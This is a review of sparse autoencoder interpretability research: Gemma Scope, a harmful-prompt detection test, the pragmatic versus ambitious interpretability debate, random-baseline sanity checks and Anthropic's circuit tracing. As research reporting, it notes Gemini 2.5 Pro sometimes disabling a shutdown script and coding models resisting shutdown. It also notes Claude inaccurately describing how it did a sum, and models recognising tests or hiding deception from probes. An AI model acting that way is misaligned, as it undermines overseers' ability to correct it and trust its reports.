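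The Google DeepMind team explained its reasons for investing in SAEs much later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), after it had changed course. It had hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems in the field far easier.

### Autoencoders for other people's research

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024 and said it hoped the release would enable more ambitious interpretability research. Gemma 2 is a family of models that anyone can download. Lieberum and colleagues argued that outside researchers needed the SAEs because, unlike probes and steering, SAEs could be very expensive and difficult to train. Most work on modern models had covered a single layer, and Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their largest SAEs on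 private models.

Lieberum and colleagues also called SAEs an immature technique. Researchers still had to learn how to measure the quality of SAEs, train them efficiently and apply them to real tasks. The team presented these gaps as reasons for urgent research, so uncertainty about how well the method worked was part of the case for the investment.

Studying how features in different layers interact requires SAEs throughout a model. The team therefore trained SAEs of two dictionary sizes at three locations in every layer of a 2-billion-parameter model with 26 layers and a 9-billion-parameter model with 42, making 408 in all. Others cover selected layers in more detail, including three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. The team also released versions with different levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. Google DeepMind used its resources to cover many locations, while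 Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had more latents at one location than the roughly 30 million in Gemma Scope's entire main release.

Training a single SAE took fairly modest computing power. One with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 lists of activations on eight of Google's older AI chips, so 8 billion lists would take about a day. Supplying the data was harder, because the disks had to deliver more than a gibibyte (about a gigabyte) every second to keep one training job busy on the 9-billion-parameter model. The team built servers that read the data once and shared it among several jobs. Google DeepMind reported the computing power and storage it used, but does not appear to have published how much money it spent.

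### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported testing whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as difficult as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some practical task easier. They chose to detect user prompts that ask for help with something harmful. The correct label was "harmful" even if the prompt contained a successful jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get around a model's refusals.

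The researchers expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, because probes learn from labelled examples and SAEs do not. They thought SAEs might do better on out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from the training examples. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns. A classifier limited to a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, should have less opportunity to do so.

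To test this, they changed both the sources of the prompts and the ways of disguising them:

| | Training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two different jailbreak prompts |
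| Harmless tasks using the same text | Count the words, or ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The harmless tasks keep the alarming words but change the request, so a classifier that only looked for those words would get them wrong. The researchers also set aside 1,014 examples of the same kind as the training data for a test on more familiar material.

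All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The simplest SAE-based classifier used one latent. Others used a weighted combination of 2 to 50 latents, chosen for how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts in the training data. The researchers usually took each latent's highest activation in the prompt. In a separate test, they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see whether the SAE had lost relevant information.

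They scored the linear probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the familiar test data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training examples and do well on the in-distribution test. However, these classifiers did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution data, where the linear probe remained almost perfect. The researchers had predicted the opposite for high-quality SAEs.

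Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations reduced a linear probe's score by only 0.0018 on the familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution data, the probe would put roughly one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 using the original activations.

Smith and colleagues wondered whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. They tried using conversations to train new SAEs and to fine-tune existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the best single latent and the linear probe.

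The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs because the linear probes benefited from the removal of a fault that an SAE had exposed. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before running the final tests. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the fault using linear probes alone, although other researchers had found similar faults with simpler methods.

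### The decision to do less research on SAEs

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that the team would make basic SAE research a lower priority. They found the harmful-intent results disheartening, but said these alone would not have changed their plans. Other teams had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs for classification, steering or removing knowledge from a model. Most of the successes that included a clear comparison with simpler methods were in niche or contrived settings. SAEs also had known faults, such as absorption and weak activations that were hard to interpret. The team thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

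The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when SAEs seemed like they might transform the rest of interpretability. This now looked less likely, so the team speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. It still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations and did not want everyone to stop working on them.

The experiment did not show why the SAEs had done badly, though Smith and colleagues guessed that several causes were involved. Harmful intent might not correspond to any simple combination of the model's concepts, or the labels might reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. The SAEs might have learned the right concepts poorly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns as clearly as real signs of harm. Better training could fix some of these problems, but if even a perfect SAE could not isolate a concept as important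 as harmful intent, the method might have a fundamental limitation.

The Google DeepMind team recommended that future work investigate such failures instead of making small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity, and suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute. The team planned to compare models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

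### What the test says about the dictionary

The main objection came from Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, in an exchange on X that he copied into the comments. Nanda had said that the experiment tested two early hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and that they would decompose activations completely. Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a classifier using a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. They did not in this case, but he thought the result showed a limitation of interpretability in general more than a fault in SAEs.

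Another commenter imagined a model that uses the concept "schmarmful" instead of "harmful", where the two agree on almost all of the benchmark's labels. A perfect SAE would find "schmarmful", but a linear probe could still score higher by learning the benchmark's definition. The commenter suggested that predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request, would be a fairer test.

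Nanda told Marks that this experiment alone had not changed his mind. He had also considered SAEs' failures on other tasks, their known faults and the narrowness of their successes. He still thought the result counted against them, because people care about detecting harmful intent, and SAEs should be useful for such tasks if researchers are going to justify them on practical grounds. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the linear probe's. He took the large gap to mean either that harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or that the SAEs had failed to find it. The team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

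Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers that used only a few latents. It is less convincing for the probes on the full reconstruction, which could use everything the SAE had preserved and still did worse on new data. This result is direct evidence that the decomposition was incomplete, although the loss was fairly small and does not show that the individual latents were wrong.

The two sides agreed on more than the objection suggests. Marks later accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model should be much less optimistic about SAEs. He had never relied on that hope, and thought even a vague understanding could be useful. He also thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier should use or ignore, based on what the latents meant. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, said he had become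 less optimistic about interpretability as a whole and believed SAEs had not yet delivered enough to match the investment in them.

### The pragmatic approach

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had gone further, writing that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards "pragmatic interpretability". In this approach, a project should aim at a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a "North Star". Researchers cannot yet study future AI systems, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that should indicate progress towards the North Star. For example, researchers who want to uncover hidden goals in future systems could give a current model a secret goal and ask colleagues to find it.

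The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It thought it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one, and the team did not know what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. It had established that SAEs still worked on frontier models, but had learned little about whether they could make any activation interpretable.

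In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, the period leading up to the first Gemma Scope. The team had therefore invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before it had a good way to tell whether they were useful. Nanda found the work more productive once the team began testing what SAEs could do. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but they performed worse than linear probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

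Researchers the team supervised had made one such unexpected discovery while using SAEs to study false answers. They found latents that indicated whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or give that response to a simple question.

Google DeepMind also recommended trying the simplest methods first. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the system would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When they made it clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always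 complied. They did not need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

The reasons the team gave for changing course had little to do with SAEs. Newer models showed behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when someone was testing them. Steering had already helped Anthropic with this problem when it audited a Claude model. The team denied that it changed direction because it needed to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had considerable freedom to pursue long-term goals.

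Some readers thought the new approach would discourage important discoveries. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled even more if they had considered only work likely to pay off within ten years. The team had already conceded that basic science might produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and agreed that some researchers should pursue it. But it thought too many did so because they enjoyed it, and recommended checking after a few weeks whether a line of research had produced anything an objective test could confirm.

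Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gave the example of a lie detector that scores well because it detects explicit statements such as "I should lie now", but misses more careful deception. One commenter worried that methods might work on current models but fail on later ones. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the beginning of its answer, but a more capable model might recognise the trick.

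### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the SAE for GPT-4, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025 (Gao, 2025). He argued that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. He compared pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, which can confuse and mislead, whereas a proper debugger lets programmers see many of their mistaken assumptions at once. He also thought that researchers who understood why a safety method worked would be more likely to know when it might fail on a very different system. He later added that this was his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

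Gao disagreed that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to start with easier ones. Redwood had abandoned interpretability after disappointing results on tests of this kind, but Gao saw the tests as a way to measure improvement.

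His best evidence of progress was OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, which involves training new models to have simpler circuits. He compared these circuits with the 2022 circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small. The older circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The new circuits used only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. They also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value across the model's general training text.

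The comparison is not entirely fair because OpenAI trained the new models to be easier to interpret, whereas GPT-2 small already existed. Gao acknowledged this and added that most randomly chosen parts of the new models were much harder to understand than the selected circuits. Circuit sparsity could not itself scale to frontier models. Gao hoped that fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2. He accepted that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefits justified the attempt.

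One commenter questioned whether the goal made sense. An AI system contains far more detail than a person can remember, and answering even a narrow question requires confidence that nothing elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. Backup components like those in the name-choosing circuit make that hard to be sure of. The commenter argued that if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, their aim is hard to distinguish from that of pragmatic interpretability. A supporter of Gao responded to a different concern, that training a model to pass a safety test can teach it to hide the behaviour the test detects. The supporter replied that a deeper understanding might let researchers correct the cause instead.

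Google DeepMind and Gao disagree less about funding than about what should count as success in the meantime. Google DeepMind wanted more researchers to choose pragmatic work, but it called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and did not want everyone to abandon it. It wants ambitious research to show its value on practical tasks, while Gao would also accept more faithful explanations. The team's experience with reconstruction error is a good reason to be wary of measures that do not involve a practical task. But Gao's tests are more demanding than reconstruction error because they check whether people's explanations are correct. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, proposed combining elements of the two approaches because each captured something important that the other missed.

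### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after explaining its pragmatic approach, the team released a larger collection. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reported that the project had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope had stored about a fifth as much data and produced hundreds of billions of parameters. The new release covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

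Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* listed SAEs for every layer of every model, whereas the original release had covered only three layers of the largest model. The new release also includes transcoders, which learn to predict the output of part of a network from its input, and related tools that cover several layers at once. Both help researchers trace how one feature affects another. Each base-model SAE also has a version trained further for the chat model, an approach that Smith and colleagues had recommended after their experiment on harmful requests.

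In the announcement, the team acknowledged that it had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The release is consistent with that decision, since the team had always said that SAEs remained useful for investigating unexpected behaviour, and it could still supply tools that most outside researchers could not afford to make. The team still invested heavily in SAEs after the change, and the second collection used several times as much storage as the one it had released when scaling SAEs was a main goal.

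It is too early to judge the benefits of the second collection. Outside researchers have started to use it, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which examines how further training changes a model. But the team's own standard would also require evidence that the autoencoders solve problems simpler methods cannot.

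## Tests of the evidence that had justified scaling

Google DeepMind's disappointing experiment on harmful prompts covered only one task, but the case for scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had rested on broader evidence. SAEs reconstructed activations well, language models could describe many of the latents, and changing a latent often changed the output as expected. That evidence was a good reason to scale only if a poor dictionary would have scored noticeably worse. Several groups tested this on open models in 2025 and 2026.

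### Dictionaries with random parts

If training discovers real features, fixing an SAE's encoder or decoder at random values should do serious damage. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The SAE can learn when to use a direction but cannot change it.
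- With a frozen encoder, random numbers fix the pattern that each latent responds to. The SAE can learn only how strong a match must be and which direction to add.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point).

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same data from a middle layer of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents. They measured interpretability with automated scores, as earlier studies had. In sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. In causal editing, they moved latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still predict that its people speak French.

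The best baseline on each test came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these scores come from different baselines. The full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, are more mixed:

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
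| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone. In a test on Llama 3, one frozen SAE reconstructed nothing and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore a poor result. The frozen encoder also did badly on interpretability, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

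The soft-frozen decoder did better, but it was also much less random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so the limit left plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a latent had practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a latent may be useful without coming that close. Their stricter test, which raised the limit to 0.95, is more persuasive. It allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to the start, yet the sparse probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68.

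Across two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The results show that a high score means little until someone has measured a random baseline's score, but they do not show that SAEs learn nothing. The researchers described them as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues had compared latents with random directions in 2023, but without training an SAE around those directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that a large dictionary also inflates the probing scores, because some of its many latents will match a concept by chance.

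Tests on artificial data showed more clearly that an SAE can explain most of the variance in its data without finding the underlying features. Conjecture's encouraging test in 2022 had used 512 features in 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in real SAEs. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found only three features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible.

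When some artificial features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, and TopK's advantage disappeared in the frozen tests on real activations. Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it.

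### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mentioned earlier under its original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

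In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. A third version used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

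They then trained SAEs on all the versions. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated them. For the largest Pythia model, the results for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The random versions did worse than the trained one at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues noted that this was consistent with Anthropic's 2023 study, in which a trained one-layer model had done better than a random one. A reassuring result from a very small model may therefore not hold for larger ones.

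The researchers suggested that random networks score well because text has sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. A given word appears rarely, and a latent that responds only to that word is easy to describe. To look for a difference that the scores did not show, they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

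This is evidence that SAEs on trained models find more abstract properties. It also means a good average interpretability score cannot show whether they have. The earlier chess experiment easily separated trained from random networks, but it tested for facts about the board. Heap and colleagues also argued that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

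*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors built from SAE latents with detectors built from the original activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The SAE probes were trained on 16 or 128 latents, chosen because their average activations differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe.

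With so many SAEs and tasks, some SAE probes would score best by luck. So the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the choices on separate test data. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly reduced the average score.

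They had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where classifiers can easily learn accidental patterns. They tested the probes with as few as two training examples, with classes that made up as little as 5 per cent of the data, and with up to half the labels wrong. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Logistic regression also generalised better on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

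Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to Sam Marks's suggestion that people should choose latents by what they mean. On three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. Choosing latents by meaning can help, but three tasks are too few to show how often.

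*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models. Its sets of 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

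For steering, each method tried to add a concept to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The averages include difference in means (between activations with and without the concept) and LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning:

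| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection results suggest that many of the descriptions were wrong or too narrow. When the researchers used the training examples to choose a latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which was no better than prompting and about the same as a classifier that only counted words. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions were partly responsible for the SAEs' results. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where SAEs did better than linear probes but much worse than prompting.

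Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that these results understated the merits of SAEs. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because users had already tagged each post with its subject. They looked for latents that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They then discarded rare tags, as well as latents that appeared to have little effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches.

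On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so much of the performance seems to come from matching latents to the tags. Prompting still scored higher. The comparison is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected common subjects with well-matched latents, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from an existing list. Their results show that good latents for steering exist, but finding them this way requires labelled data, and SAEs were supposed to reduce the need for it.

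Jørgensen and Hansen thought prompting was a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They described steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and doubted its value in commercial products. They thought researchers could use it to confirm that a latent's description was right.

### Training metrics and newer designs

The 2024 scaling curves predicted reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* tested whether improvements on this measure made SAEs better in other ways. It trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them on eight metrics, including the sparse probing and causal editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues later used.

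The results favoured a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and the larger ones add detail. The Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than other designs on the usual training measures but came first on five of the eight metrics, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. It was the best design at keeping concepts separate, but a team choosing by reconstruction error would have rejected it.

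This is good evidence that better designs might fix some known faults, so future SAEs may not all fail in the ways the Gemma Scope SAEs did. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are worth using, because simpler methods still beat them on several of the benchmark's tasks.

Chanin (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, later concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first. Both metrics measure how deleting the latents associated with a concept affects classifiers. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both fell as the SAEs received more training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. One of the two was also extremely noisy. With 50 latents deleted, five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

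Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which gives developers the clearest signal but is a poor guide to usefulness. The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

His noise estimates also affect how to read the random baselines. On a different SAE from the same layer of Gemma 2, two single runs of the standard probing test had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to stand out from noise. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but their gap of 0.03 is still small for such an imprecise test, so the near tie may partly reflect the test's inability to detect a real difference. The interpretability test needed a difference of only about 0.016, so the trained SAEs' small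 lead there is more likely to be real.

### Searching without labels

Most of these comparisons supply labelled examples, which give the simpler methods an advantage they would not have in an open-ended investigation. Wu and colleagues accepted that SAEs and methods that need labels could complement each other. Losing on 113 labelled tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well SAEs generate new hypotheses.

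There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good at discovery, including the latent that alerted Google DeepMind to a fault in its harmful-prompt data. But their performance at discovery also has to be compared with that of other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and accidental patterns, until improved versions of simpler methods achieved similar results. Anthropic's blind auditing experiment, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, was a more direct test of discovery.

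The random baselines are also a warning to investigators who have no labels and must rely on descriptions of latents. Even Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had latents with convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

### Tests that researchers could have run before the 2024 scale-ups

The artificial-data test was probably the easiest to run, since it needed no language model. Conjecture had already run a version with fewer features in 2022, and researchers could have made it harder with little extra work. The three frozen baselines were also practical for a pilot study, since each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, or about 36 hours in total. Automated interpretability scores and sparse probing existed by 2023, but the causal editing test did not appear until early 2024.

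Researchers could also have tested random networks, because Pythia's untrained weights were public in 2023. They would have needed to include models with billions of parameters, since small ones gave more favourable results. This would have taken more compute than the frozen baselines, but Heap and colleagues used only 100 million tokens per SAE in their main experiments, compared with 40 billion for OpenAI's largest SAE.

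Other tests depended on later work. SAEBench compared designs that mostly did not exist before 2024, and the full versions of AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues' study used SAEs that the scale-ups had produced. But a smaller comparison with linear probes would have needed only labelled examples and the SAEs researchers had already trained on small models. It would have been the most informative first test for anyone hoping to use SAEs as detectors.

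## Anthropic's continued investment and its use in safety audits

In the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while Anthropic promised to do more interpretability research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had become more optimistic because researchers had recently begun to trace the steps by which a model reached an answer, and because teams had used interpretability tools to search for a fault that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. Google DeepMind had tested whether SAEs could beat linear probes at detecting something already known. Anthropic's results concerned explanation and discovery, where researchers often have no labelled examples, so the two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions.

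### Tracing the steps of an answer

A dictionary of latents suggests what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding the intermediate steps. The method first replaces the model's MLPs, which contain most of its neurons, with components that are easier to interpret.

The replacement is a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few latents at a time. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For layer *k*:

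*a*(*k*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*k*)*x*(*k*))

*y′*(*k*) = *D*(1,*k*)*a*(1) + *D*(2,*k*)*a*(2) + … + *D*(*k*,*k*)*a*(*k*)

*x*(*k*) is the residual stream at layer *k*, *a*(*k*) lists the activations of that layer's latents, and *y′*(*k*) is the predicted MLP output. *E*(*k*) and *D*(*j*,*k*) are tables of learned weights, and *D*(*j*,*k*) sets how much the latents in layer *j* contribute to the output of layer *k*. Training minimizes the sum of the squared prediction error across all layers and a sparsity penalty. The design allows for features that a model spreads over several layers, which were one of the five problems Olah listed in 2024.

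The copy is far from perfect. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder left the predicted next token unchanged on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts that the model got wrong or on which it was more than 80 per cent confident.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed and label it as unexplained error. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at the values the original model used. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

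Once these parts are fixed, the influences on each latent add together. An earlier latent's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Suppose one earlier latent has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 2 and −0.6, so the later latent receives 1.4 and is active if this is above its threshold.

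An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows running from the words of the prompt, through the latents, to the predicted word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group related latents by hand.

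The result is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or amplifying groups of latents in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the groups and their labels before measuring the effects.

### How Claude planned a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line comparing hunger to a "starving rabbit".

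A language model produces one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The graph suggested that it did so earlier, at the line break before the second line. There, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated others for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents made that word more likely at the end of the line and also helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

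When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, Claude wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break. They also inserted the latents for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

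Researchers found good evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. They had expected the opposite, and changing the supposed plan altered the whole line. But they found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not plan in the others, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and said that even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also cannot explain why attention moves information from one word to another. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step ran through attention, so the graph missed it.

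Another example is more relevant to safety. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard method of adding the units and carrying the one. Someone who relied on Claude's explanation would therefore have misunderstood how it did even a simple sum.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that training a cross-layer transcoder requires significant upfront cost and effort, but thought the clearer circuits justified them. Outsiders can now use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, to apply the method to models that already have transcoders.

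### Searching for a hidden objective

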